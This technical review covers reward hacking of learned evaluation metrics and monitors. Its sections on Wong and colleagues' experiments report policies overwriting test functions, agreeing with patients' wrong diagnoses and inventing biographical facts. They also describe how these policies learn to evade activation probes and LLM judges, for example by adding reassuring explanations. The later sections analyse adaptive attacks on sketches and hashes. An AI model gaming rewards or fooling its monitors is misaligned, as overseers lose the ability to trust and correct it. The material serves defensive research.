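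On a test set of 3,003 sentences, the English-to-German model trained on BLEURT produced one sentence 689 times and a near-copy of it 386 times. Both are garbled German praise for a hotel's location and staff. BLEURT gave this text a score of 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when the reference was "a". The entropy of the model's outputs was 6.58 bits, equivalent to choosing among 96 equally common sentences. The human references had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 different sentences. Training on BARTScore produced long repetitions of a single word, such as "Mallorca!".

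Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the German training data and suggest that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias. If so, this bias made the translation model likely to write sentences typical of hotel reviews and BLEURT likely to accept them. That would make the flaw unusually easy to find during training, because the speed of discovery depends on the product of those two probabilities.

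The researchers noticed the failure because scores on the other metrics crashed. BLEURT alone would have shown steady improvement, and the usual practice of keeping the best-scoring checkpoint would have selected a ruined model. The reward peaked between steps 1,050 and 5,750 in all eight failed runs, and by step 800 in all the others. The researchers don't report when the translations began to deteriorate, but a reward that keeps rising long after similar runs have levelled off may be a warning sign.

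Two remedies worked for BLEURT on English-to-German translation. One was to keep some of the ordinary training on human translations, with 40% or 60% of the weight. The other was to combine BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET, after which the outputs were as varied as the human references. The combination with COMET also raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. The added metric could have other flaws, as long as it didn't share BLEURT's. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments would not have revealed a flaw common to all the metrics.

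### Later failures

COMET looked fairly robust in those experiments, where the models lost at most 15% of their BLEU score. It did worse in *Translation with Thought* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning on a large language model. When COMET or a related metric was the only measure of quality, BLEU fell rapidly as the model learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. Rewarding the sum of BLEU and COMET, as *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) had also done, prevented this. A metric that is robust under one training method may therefore fail under another.

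Repairing a metric can also expose a new weakness. Many languages lack human reference translations, so *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used metrics that compare a translation with the source text. One of these metrics gave a translation −2.36 on a scale from −25 to 0, even though it was in Korean and should have been in Chinese. A policy trained on such a metric alone can end up repeating the source sentence, which the metric scores as a perfect translation.

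Liu and colleagues added a score that uses embeddings to match each source word with a translated word, which penalizes omissions and additions. But this score also rewarded copying source words, so they added a language detector. The detector worked poorly on mixed-language text, so they added a second detector to identify such text. With these checks in place, training improved the translations. One model's average rating from an LLM judge not used in training rose from 57 to 67.

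*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar sequence. A model earned a reward for writing critiques similar to human ones. When the reward measured only how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also penalized irrelevant points worked for longer, but late in training the model began writing identical critiques.

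### Embedding rewards that held

Zhang and colleagues, who rewarded Tibetan translation with the cosine between an output and its reference, report no such collapse after they added the check on the script. They used 5,000 examples for ordinary training, then about 90,000 more for reinforcement learning, with eight outputs per prompt. The average cosine rose from 0.56 to 0.72. BLEU, which was not part of the reward, also rose from 0.40 to 0.45, so at least some of the improvement was real.

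The policy received about 720,000 scores, so a lack of opportunity does not explain this result. But its learning rate was very low, 140 times lower than the one Wong and colleagues used. Its score also stopped far below what accurate translation could reach. A model trained only to imitate the human translations in the same data got an average cosine of 0.83. The policy trained on the cosine may never have reached the range where exploiting the encoder's errors would raise its score more than translating better would.

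The geometry of the reward probably helped too. Let m be the average of the reference embeddings, each of length one. An output with embedding g that ignores the prompt has an average cosine of g·m with the references, which cannot exceed ‖m‖. The square of ‖m‖ is the average cosine between two references drawn at random. If that average is 0.25, no single output can score more than 0.5 on average. If the encoder's vectors lie in a narrow cone, the average might be 0.64 and the limit 0.8. BLEURT has no such limit because it scores the two texts together instead of assigning each a fixed position.

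A developer can remove the remaining reward for generic outputs. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes training a model to write consensus statements even when its input contains malicious instructions. The reward for an output g with reference r is

2 · [cos(g, r) − cos(g, m)]

where m is the average embedding of 3,000 randomly chosen statements. If these are typical of the references, any fixed output with g·m above zero has an average reward of 2 · g·m · (1 − 1/‖m‖), which is never positive because ‖m‖ is at most 1. This rules out a profitable universal answer, but not a statement on the right topic that reaches the wrong conclusion.

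It is less clear how much the script check contributed to the Tibetan result. The only score that Zhang and colleagues report without the check comes from a run that combined the cosine with BLEU. The average cosine in that run fell from 0.56 to 0.23. Exploiting the cosine successfully would have raised it, so the drop looks more like unstable training.

They also concluded that adding BLEU to the full reward does harm, because it lowered the cosine from 0.72 to 0.62. But that comparison favors a policy trained mainly on the cosine, so the result does not contradict Ye and colleagues' finding that BLEU prevented exploitation.

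Other groups report good results with similar rewards. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) presents cosine similarity from a small encoder as a practical and effective reward for written explanations. In *RL from Teacher-Model Refinement* (2025), a translation model learned to match a teacher model's corrections, and its COMET score peaked around step 400, then stayed stable. The value of such reports depends on whether the researchers also tracked a measure outside the reward, because the reward rises whether or not the policy is exploiting it.

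### Training against probes and judges

In these translation experiments, the metric was the main reward. Wong and colleagues studied the other common arrangement, in which a task reward has a loophole and a monitor penalizes outputs that exploit it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in three environments.

| Environment | Reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | The model can overwrite the function that runs the tests |
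| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a physician, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Half of the patients suggest a wrong diagnosis |
| Biographies | Points for detail, accuracy and quality, with detail counting double | Invented facts count as detail |

The model could find all of these loopholes without special prompts or prior fine-tuning. Each experiment used ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. Each coding run lasted 400 steps and produced 102,400 outputs. Wong and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if hacks outnumbered correct solutions, or if the model had nearly stopped solving problems. Without a monitor, all ten coding runs met this definition.

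The experiments used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe that read the policy's activations and had been trained on unrelated examples of deception and similar behaviour. The other was an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, that read only the prompt and the output. The policy lost 3 points for each flag and earned 3 for each correct solution. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. The policies trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

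### How evasion developed

A policy can evade a probe by changing what it writes or by changing how it represents the same text internally. Wong and colleagues call these semantic and representation evasion. To tell them apart, they fed the trained policy's outputs through the original model. If the probe misses a hack in the original model too, the text alone is enough to evade it. If the probe catches the hack in the original model but not in the trained one, the policy's representation has changed.

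Semantic evasion came first in every run with a probe penalty. Hacking spread through mistakes the probe had made from the start, and the representations shifted only after hacking was common. Both stages happened within the first 200 steps, or 51,200 outputs. The shift was strongest in the layer the probe read and weaker in a nearby layer. The policy learned this shift from penalties alone, without access to the probe's gradients.

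The policy changed its style when it was trained against the judge. It added explanations after the code in 29% of hacks, up from 5% without a monitor, and labelled printouts of test cases in 21%, up from 5%. Comments admitting that the code was broken or unfinished, which made hacks easier to catch, fell from 42% of hacks to 6%. The judge had been instructed not to trust comments and explanations.

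These traits explain little of the judge's failure, however. The correlation between the added explanations and the judge's accuracy was only −0.03. Responses that began directly with code were a stronger sign of a missed hack (−0.13), but they became less common when the policy was trained against the judge, so the policy evidently did not adopt every trait associated with the judge's mistakes.

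In the first three seeds, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the same outputs to three judges not used in training. Their accuracy fell by 34%, 33% and 30%, though with only three seeds the true falls could be anywhere from about 12% to 51%. The judges may share weaknesses, or the prompt they all received may have been at fault. Either way, a second judge that a developer keeps as an independent check may also be less accurate on the policy's outputs.

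### Why random errors did less harm

Wong and colleagues made their random-error monitors by flipping some of the true labels. The 70% and 90% accurate versions matched or beat comparable real monitors at both suppressing hacking and preserving honest performance.

Expected rewards explain the result for the 90% monitor. A successful hack earns 3.5 points but loses 3 if flagged, which happens 90% of the time, so it averages 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. When hacking typically began to spread, an honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and was flagged by mistake 10% of the time, so it averaged 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, more than a successful hack.

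The table extends this calculation to the other monitors. For the real ones, it uses their error rates on stored outputs before training.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest outputs flagged | Reward for hacking | Reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
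| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Hacking yielded more reward than honesty under the probe before the policy had learned to evade it, and about the same reward under the judge. Some of the failure was therefore due to weak monitors rather than evasion. A monitor with random errors would have needed at least 82.5% accuracy to make honesty the better choice.

However, expected rewards do not explain the success of the 70% monitor, because hacking also had the higher expected reward under that monitor. By this measure, the monitor was about as weak as the probe, since both reduced the advantage of hacking by about 1.2 points. The important difference is probably that the probe's errors were systematic, so the policy could learn to exploit them.

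### Stronger judges and specialized probes

Accuracy on stored outputs did not predict which judge would work best in training. Qwen3 235B and a more capable model, GLM 5.1, both caught 67% of hacks at a false-positive rate of about 4%. The policy trained with Qwen3 as the judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, while the one trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4%. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, but Wong and colleagues tested only four judges. Reasoning before answering helped Qwen3 and hurt GLM 5.1.

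They also trained a probe on actual hacks from three unmonitored coding runs, and it caught 92% of hacks in a held-out test. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty, no run ended in reward hacking and the policy's representations did not shift. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the representations shifted about as much as with the original probe. Even a different order of training data brought back representation evasion. A developer could rarely afford a complete unmonitored run just to build a probe for repeating that run.

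### Penalties and screening

The policy learned to hack despite a weak penalty. Stronger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better. The correlation between the monitor's share of the early reward signal and the rate of hacking was −0.65. But a larger share was also associated with more representation evasion.

The strongest penalties sometimes left the policy unable to do the task. When the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, the policy degenerated in 40% of runs, writing short programs that made no attempt at the problem. If the monitor penalizes nearly every attempt in a GRPO group, an unflagged non-answer gets an above-average reward and becomes more common. Degeneration was otherwise rare, with 12 cases in the study's 670 runs.

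A penalty can also damage a monitor in a run that looks successful. In one run, Wong and colleagues set the probe's threshold so low that it flagged about 60% of outputs at first. The policy never hacked, so every flag was a false alarm, and training gradually shifted the policy's representations until the flags almost disappeared. Over the same run, the probe's detection rate on stored hacks fell from 89% to 48%. This drop was not visible in the outputs, and if hacking had started later, the developer would have had a much weaker monitor.

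Screening prevented representation evasion of the probe entirely. The policy gains nothing from hiding a flagged output if that output has no effect on training. But semantic evasion continued, because hacks that the probe missed still earned the full reward. Screening did not help with the judge.

Four of ten runs ended in reward hacking even when the true labels decided which outputs to drop from training. The labels counted an output as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and passed them with a wrong solution. An output that overwrote the tests but had a correct solution stayed in training and earned full reward, which also reinforced overwriting the tests. Failed attempts at hacking stayed in too. The policy could therefore still learn the components of a hack, even though screening removed the reward for the finished one. A broader monitor that also flags such attempts would help,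 but it would discard more good outputs.

### Easier tasks and the other environments

Giving the policy easier problems reduced hacking without any change to the monitor. The model could initially solve 20% of the standard coding problems, and every unmonitored run on them hacked. On an easier set, where it could initially solve 49%, only 60% of runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set made almost no difference, so the easier problems did not just delay hacking. Solving more problems raises the expected reward for honest attempts and, under GRPO, reduces the advantage of a hack.

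Wong and colleagues then combined these lessons in the other two environments, using easier tasks, lower thresholds and either a stronger judge or a probe that screened outputs. In medical chat, both monitors reduced hacking to the rate of a policy trained without the loophole. The probe's threshold flagged 48% of acceptable answers on stored data. This may be tolerable in screening, where a false alarm means losing one training example, but would be impractical for monitoring a deployed system.

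The biography results were more uneven. The improved judge reduced hacking by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe caught 68% of hacks in stored data but about 30% of those that emerged in training. The judge only partly restored honesty, as the share of accurate claims was 0.32, compared with 0.11 in unmonitored training and 0.49 without the loophole.

### Differences between these monitors and embeddings

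A frozen encoder that reads only the output is immune to representation evasion because it gives the same text the same vector, whatever changes inside the policy. It is still vulnerable to semantic evasion, which came first in these experiments and was enough for hacking to spread. Screening's clearest benefit was preventing representation evasion, so it may do little for an embedding monitor. It did not help the judge, which also read only text.

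An embedding monitor's errors also follow patterns, so it too should be at a disadvantage to a monitor with random errors. It is harder to predict how quickly a policy would learn those patterns. The judge could in principle follow a program's logic, while the one line that matters may barely change an averaged embedding. But a reassuring explanation could mislead the judge, and it might not move an embedding toward the honest examples.

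Adding recent hacks to an embedding monitor's references would resemble training a probe on actual hacks. Updating the references during a run would take much less compute than retraining a probe, but no experiment here tested whether the updates could keep up with changes in the policy.

These numbers may not hold in other settings, because they come from one 4-billion-parameter policy that answered without reasoning first, and from loopholes that the researchers knew in advance and could label exactly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a policy can also learn to fool a monitor that reads its reasoning. A larger policy might find subtler evasions than added explanations and printouts, but it might also solve more problems honestly and so have less to gain from hacking.

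## How many adaptive queries a fixed embedding can survive

A frozen encoder does not change during training, so whatever a policy learns about the encoder's mistakes stays useful. Computer scientists have studied a simplified version in which a system uses a fixed, secret function to compress long vectors into short ones, then answers questions about the long vectors using only the short ones. An attacker chooses each new vector after seeing the earlier answers. For one class of functions, linear sketches, theorists now know almost exactly how many answers the system can give before it starts to fail.

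### Linear sketches

A linear sketch multiplies a vector v of n numbers by a fixed matrix A with k rows, where k is much smaller than n. The result, Av, consists of k weighted sums of the entries of v, called measurements. The standard task is to estimate the length ‖v‖ from these measurements. If the entries of A are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/k, ‖Av‖ is usually close to ‖v‖. Because Au − Av = A(u − v), the same sketch also estimates the distance between two vectors u and v, so it can serve as a simple similarity monitor.

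For any vector chosen without knowledge of A, the chance of a large error shrinks exponentially as k grows. If that chance is one in a thousand for some k, tripling k reduces it to roughly one in a billion. The sketch can then answer a million queries fixed in advance with about a 0.1% chance of making at least one large error.

This guarantee covers each vector separately, not all vectors at once. Since k is smaller than n, some nonzero vectors have Av = 0, and the system cannot distinguish them from the zero vector. Someone who knows A can compute such a vector directly, but vectors picked at random will almost never come close to one. The question is how quickly an attacker who starts with no knowledge of A can learn enough from the answers to find one.

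### The quadratic limit

Hardt and Woodruff (2012) proved in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* that an attacker can always make a linear sketch fail with a number of queries at most polynomial in k. Their attack learns the directions that the sketch measures. The attacker can then send the zero vector half the time and a long vector v with Av = 0 the other half, where A is the sketch matrix. Both vectors have the same sketch, so no method that sees only the sketch can identify which one was sent with probability above one half.

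Later work reduced this polynomial, which can still be very large. *One Attack to Rule Them All* (Cohen, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier results showing that about k adaptive queries are enough to break several popular sketches when the system computes its answers with the standard formula. For broad classes of sketches that count the distinct items in a set, the paper proves that about k² queries are enough whatever formula the system uses.

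Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, proved a similar result for lengths in October 2026. For every hidden k-by-n matrix with n > 40k, and every relative error α between 0 and 1, their attack uses

O(k + α²k² log(2 + α²k)) queries

where O(·) leaves out a constant factor. With a probability of at least 0.9, it produces a run of consecutive queries on which a constant fraction of the answers have a relative error of order α. The attacker can bring this fraction as close to one half as desired.

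The theorem holds even when the responder, the party that answers the queries, has unlimited computing power and knows the attack, the full history, A and the distribution from which the attacker will draw the next vector. The responder can also change how it answers after every query. Its only disadvantage is that it cannot see the new vector itself. The attacker sees only the answers, which can be single bits that classify each vector as short or long.

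The attack needs fewer queries when the relative error α is smaller. When α is about 1/√k, the term α²k² is about k, so a number of queries proportional to k is enough.

### Why accurate answers leak the hidden directions

Each query in Cohen and Stemmer's attack is a vector with a signal w, a number near 1, in one coordinate and noise spread over 40k other coordinates. The noise has nearly the same total length in every query, so whether the whole vector is short or long depends on w.

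The responder cannot observe w directly. The best estimate it can compute from the sketch has the form

T = w + X

where X is an error caused by the noise. X is a weighted sum of the noise values, and the weights depend on A. If the responder's answers follow w accurately, they must also follow X to some extent, because the responder cannot separate the two. Among vectors with the same w, it will therefore answer "long" more often when the noise happens to make X positive.

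Because the attacker generated the noise, it can check which noise patterns tend to accompany which answers. Each pattern reveals almost nothing, but the average over many queries points partly along the hidden direction that determines X. The attacker then concentrates more of the noise in that direction, which makes T less informative about w while barely changing the lengths of the vectors, and eventually the responder makes many errors.

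Random answers would hide the direction, but about half of them would be wrong, which is what the attacker wants. The responder can also create misleading correlations by basing its answers partly on irrelevant parts of the sketch. In Cohen and Stemmer's bounds, dealing with this adds only a logarithmic factor for the attacker.

### What noise can achieve

The simplest defence is to divide the k measurements into many small independent sketches and use a new one for each query. The system can then answer a number of queries roughly proportional to k.

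The system can do better by reusing all the small sketches and adding noise. This method comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics while limiting how much they reveal about any one person's record. Here, the random matrices are treated as the records. The system might, for example, publish a noisy median of the sketches' estimates, so that no single matrix has much influence on the answer. The information leaked then grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer, 2025) explains that about √t sketches are enough for t adaptive queries, so 100 sketches can support on the order of 10,000 answers instead of 100.

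At constant accuracy, Cohen and Stemmer's attack limits any defence of a fixed linear sketch to about k² adaptive queries, up to a logarithmic factor. At higher accuracy a gap remains, because the known general defences guarantee only about α⁴k² answers. With k = 128 and α = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is about 1.6 answers, compared with about 164 for α²k². Cohen and Stemmer reach α²k² in two special cases: when the responder knows the mean and covariance of the noise, and when it keeps a record of earlier queries and k is at least about α⁻⁴, which is 10,000 for α = 0.1.

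Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer found a different way to exceed the query limit for sketches that count distinct items. Their system can answer exponentially many queries if each item appears in at most about k² of them. In simulations, it handled 12 to 100 times as many queries as the usual analysis would allow. If embeddings behaved similarly, a policy working on varied prompts might take longer to break a monitor than one that repeats the same phrases. But reward makes successful phrases more common, so this advantage could shrink during training.

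### Applying the limit to a monitor

The reward-hacking encoder of Belenky and colleagues produces 128 numbers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a linear sketch of that size could survive 128² = 16,384 adaptive queries. Each of Wong and colleagues' coding runs produced 102,400 outputs, so by the same estimate a sketch would need √102,400 = 320 measurements to survive one run.

The constants could change these figures greatly. Cohen and Stemmer did not try to make theirs small, and except at very high accuracy, each round of the attack in their proof uses at least 1,920 × k queries. For k = 128 that is 245,760, more than twice the length of Wong and colleagues' run. But attacks on sketches that use standard formulas need only about k queries, or 128 by the same rough measure. So even for a linear sketch, 16,384 is not a prediction of when a particular system will fail.

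The comparison is even looser for a trained encoder, because encoders are nonlinear and Cohen and Stemmer leave open whether similar attacks work on nonlinear representations. Their theorem applies to a linear layer inside a larger network if the attacker can choose that layer's inputs freely. The theorem then holds for any later part of the network, even one that developers retrain after every query. The attack can end with inputs whose sketches lack the information needed for a correct answer, and retraining cannot restore it. Developers who keep fitting new probes to the same encoder may face the same problem.

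White-box attacks on learned hashes give little reason to expect that nonlinearity makes an encoder harder to attack, though it might. The theory's results for the defender also don't apply to trained encoders, because they assume a random matrix that is accurate on almost any input fixed in advance. Frias's audit showed that a trained encoder can be wrong even on ordinary inputs.

A policy also has less freedom than Cohen and Stemmer's attacker, who can send any list of real numbers. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker doesn't need such fine control, by adapting Hardt and Woodruff's attack to use only whole numbers against sketches whose matrices also contain only whole numbers. Being limited to text is a much tighter restriction, especially if the text must also earn a task reward. It probably slows the search, but these theorems don't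 determine by how much.

The search itself, however, is similar to reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy outputs a vector μ + σz, where z is Gaussian noise. The policy-gradient update for μ is the average of the product of z and the reward, divided by σ. Cohen and Stemmer's attacker computes the same kind of average, with the responder's answers in place of the reward. The attacker uses this average to reshape the noise instead of moving μ, but both methods find a direction by combining many weak correlations.

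Replacing a monitor's numerical score with a flag would offer little protection, because the theorem holds even for one-bit answers and the order of the bound would not change. In training, though, the flag is mixed with the task reward, so each answer is less informative than in the theorem.

The biggest difference is in what counts as an error. Cohen and Stemmer's responder fails when it misjudges the length of the original vector. A monitor doesn't need to preserve distances between raw texts, and a good encoder should shrink the distance between paraphrases, so an error in length may have nothing to do with harm. Their attacker also benefits from errors of every kind, while training amplifies only those that raise the reward. For all these reasons, an embedding monitor may fail before k² queries or last beyond them.

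### Missed matches in a fast index

A monitor with good embeddings can still fail because of how it searches its references. Comparing every output with millions of stored vectors is slow, so large systems often use an approximate index. One classic type uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts items into buckets so that similar items are likely to land in the same bucket.

In the version for bit strings, the index consists of several tables. Each table puts strings in the same bucket if they have the same bits at that table's randomly selected positions. The system compares a new string only with references that share a bucket with it in at least one table. It misses a nearby reference if the new string differs from that reference in at least one selected position in every table.

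Let δ be the probability of such a miss for a string fixed in advance. Random sampling takes about 1/δ queries to find one. Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, proved that an adaptive search needs only

O(log(cr) · log(1/δ)) queries

where r is the distance within which the index should find a match, and cr is the largest distance at which it may return one. With δ = one in a million and cr = 64, this is about 6 × 20 = 120 queries instead of a million, ignoring constants. The adaptive search is so much faster because a lost match can reveal a bit position that the remaining tables depend on. Changing that one bit disables at least one of them, so the search makes progress while staying close to the reference.

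The attacker needs to know the reference but not which positions the tables use. The proof assumes that every other reference is at least 2cr away, and it guarantees success in only about a quarter of attempts. On most of the datasets that Kapralov and colleagues tested, the search reliably produced misses only at distances much larger than r, where the index is not required to return a match, so some real collections are in less danger than the theorem implies.

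An operator can remove this weakness by comparing each output with every reference, which is practical for a short list. Kapralov and colleagues also point to a more robust index, but its full guarantee can increase the space required by a factor proportional to the number of bits per string. Neither remedy corrects mistakes in the embeddings.

### Hashes that stay correct under attack

Cryptographers have designed hashes that remain reliable even when the attacker knows exactly how they work. A property-preserving hash consists of a function h, which shortens each input, and an algorithm Eval, which determines from two hashes whether the original inputs have some relation P. For example, P(x, y) could be 1 if x and y differ in at least t bits and 0 otherwise. The hash is robust if no efficient attacker who knows h can find, with more than negligible probability, inputs x and y for which

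Eval(h(x), h(y)) ≠ P(x, y)

Such pairs may exist, but finding them must be computationally infeasible. These hashes avoid the quadratic limit by handling only bit strings rather than arbitrary real vectors, and by growing longer as t increases.

Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin (2021), in *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions*, constructed a property-preserving hash function for the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits in which two strings differ. Their method turns each string into a set whose elements each record a position and its bit. It then adds a numerical code for each element to several cells of a table, which is the hash. Subtracting one string's table from the other's cancels the elements they share. If few differences remain, some cell contains the code of only one element. The algorithm removes that element from the other cells, which exposes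 more elements, and repeats this until it has counted them all. If it gets stuck, it reports that the strings are at least t bits apart.

An attacker could cause a wrong count by finding a combination of elements whose codes add up to look like a different element. Fleischhacker and colleagues proved that finding such a combination is as hard as a well-studied problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

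The drawback is the length of the hash, which is roughly λ²t bits times a logarithm of the input length, where λ is the security parameter. With λ = 128, t = 10 and an input of a million bits, the hash would be more than three million bits long, which is longer than the input. An earlier construction needs only about λt bits, but it is slower and depends on a newer, less studied assumption.

No construction can make the hash very short. For inputs of ℓ bits and an error probability of at most δ, Fleischhacker and colleagues proved a minimum length of

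Ω(t · log(min{ℓ/t, 1/δ})) bits

where Ω(·) again leaves out a constant factor. The proof stores t − 1 symbols in a string in such a way that distance tests on its hash recover all of them. The hash must therefore contain as much information as the symbols. This holds even without an attacker. For a million-bit input, t = 1,000 and δ below one in a thousand, the minimum is on the order of 10,000 bits.

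Pictures need a different distance, because a pixel's brightness can change by a small or large amount. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar, 2025) presents the first such hash for the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all pixel values. Its test limits the total increase and the total decrease separately. From (2, 1, 0, 4) to (3, 0, 1, 4), for example, the increases add up to 2 and the decreases to 1.

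The hash never misses a pair within both limits, so even an attacker who knows every detail of it cannot evade it with small changes. Asghar and colleagues did not prove a similar guarantee against collisions. They estimate that two unrelated 224-by-224-pixel colour pictures would collide with probability below 2^−51, but an attacker who knows the hash might be able to construct a collision.

The scheme is practical only for very small changes. The hash has about t · log₂ n bits for a picture with n pixel values, where t is the sum of the two limits. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the hash is shorter than the picture only if the allowed change averages less than about half a brightness level out of 256. The attacks on perceptual hashes often changed pixels by about a tenth of the full range, or 25 levels. Asghar and colleagues divided each picture into 1,000 blocks to save time,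 and a comparison took 0.013 seconds per block for changes of 1% and 0.26 seconds for 14%. Without parallel processing, comparing two pictures would take 13 seconds for changes of 1% and more than four minutes for 14%.

Exact bit distance is the wrong standard for text, because an instruction with its meaning reversed can share more bits with the original than a faithful paraphrase does. An operator could convert embeddings to bits and apply a property-preserving hash to those, but the hash would reproduce the encoder's mistakes. A monitor with access to the complete output can also compute exact distances without a hash. Cryptography does not help with the harder problem of choosing a distance that matches meaning.

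### Secret keys and fresh randomness

Operators often keep a monitor's weights secret or make its function depend on a secret key. Cohen and Stemmer's theorem assumes the matrix is secret, so it shows how many queries such secrecy can withstand. Hardt and Woodruff's attack runs in polynomial time, so cryptography designed to resist only efficient attackers can't protect a linear sketch. Secrecy is still worthwhile because it forces the attacker to use queries, as it did with PhotoDNA until the design became public.

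Fresh randomness in the answers slows the attacker but does not hide a consistent mistake for long. Suppose an operator randomly reverses 10% of a deterministic monitor's verdicts. The monitor now has a 10% chance of flagging an output it used to miss and a 90% chance of flagging one it used to catch. The policy can still learn from that difference of 80 percentage points. For linear sketches, Cohen and Stemmer show that rounding, clipping or adding noise to the best available prediction still allows an attack with O(k + α²k²) queries, slightly fewer than their general attack needs.

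Changing the representation could help more. Cohen and Stemmer suggest periodically replacing the part that compresses the input, so that directions learned from earlier answers become less useful. By the rough k² measure, seven successive sketches of 128 measurements each would handle 102,400 queries. That is 896 measurements in total, while a single sketch would need 320, so replacement is less efficient if the operator can use a longer sketch from the start.

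Almost nothing the attacker has learned about a random matrix helps against a new one. Encoders are harder to refresh. Applying a new random projection to the same embeddings removes only the errors the old projection introduced. Training a new encoder changes more, but two encoders trained on similar data may share many mistakes. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, even LLM judges that took no part in training became much less accurate on the policy's outputs. If encoders share errors to the same degree, replacing one would remove only a small part of the errors the policy had learned to exploit.

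## What certified robustness guarantees

The proofs behind property-preserving hashes cover every efficient attacker, but only for exact distances such as the number of differing bits. Certified robustness offers a more limited proof for learned encoders. A certificate is a radius around one particular input within which the monitor's verdict provably does not change. If v(x) is the verdict on an output x, and d measures the size of a change, a certificate for x is a number ρ such that

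v(x′) = v(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ρ

The proof covers every change within the radius, so an attacker who stays within it gains nothing from knowing the weights or sending more queries.

Surviving known attacks is much weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate, since an attack can fail just because its search was poor. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which researchers show that a new defence withstands current attacks, and then a stronger or better-tuned attack weakens it.

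Brau and colleagues also point out that a certificate shows a verdict is stable, not that it is correct. If a monitor misses a harmful output and that verdict has a certified radius of 0.25, the monitor also misses every version of the output within that radius.

### The Lipschitz certificate

An encoder f has Lipschitz constant L if it stretches the distance between any two inputs x and x′ by at most a factor of L: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

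Suppose the monitor flags x because its embedding lies within a distance t of a bad reference r, with a margin m to spare, so that D(x, r) = t − m. For any changed version x′, the triangle inequality gives

D(x′, r) ≤ D(x, r) + ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ t − m + L · ‖x′ − x‖

The right-hand side stays at or below t as long as ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ m/L, so no change smaller than m/L can stop the monitor from flagging x. The same argument works for an unflagged output, where m is the amount by which the distance to its nearest reference exceeds the threshold.

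With t = 0.6 and D(x, r) = 0.35, the margin is 0.25, so the certified radius is 0.25 if L = 1 but only 0.005 if L = 50. Even 0.25 is small for a picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of total size 0.25 averages 0.0006 per value, or about a sixth of one brightness level out of 255. The attacks on perceptual hashes often used changes of 0.1 per pixel, more than 150 times as much.

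The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the network's layers. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the common ReLU step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the bound is 2^20, or about a million, and a margin of 0.25 certifies a radius of 0.00000024. The network's real constant may be far smaller, but the certified radius has to be calculated from the bound.

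Developers therefore build networks whose layers all have a Lipschitz constant of 1, often by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal so that they preserve lengths. They also have to train for large margins. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one small photograph. An ordinary network's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of 0.24.

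Such networks used to be small, but in *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. Their best model classified 57.0% of the test pictures correctly, and 41.2% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 36/255, or about 0.14. A separate model, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% and 22.4% on the same two measures. Larger certified radii lowered accuracy considerably, although accuracy was still improving as the models grew.

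A certificate can also be wrong if the program that computes it has a bug. Brau and colleagues describe an audit by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, who found exploitable errors in the reference code of one certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST digits at a radius of 1.58, although many attacks within that radius succeeded. Another error can come from a common method of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

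### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies that Sun and colleagues used to defend hashes, gives certificates for any network, including those with no useful bound on L. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the two most common verdicts, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The certified radius is

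ρ = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

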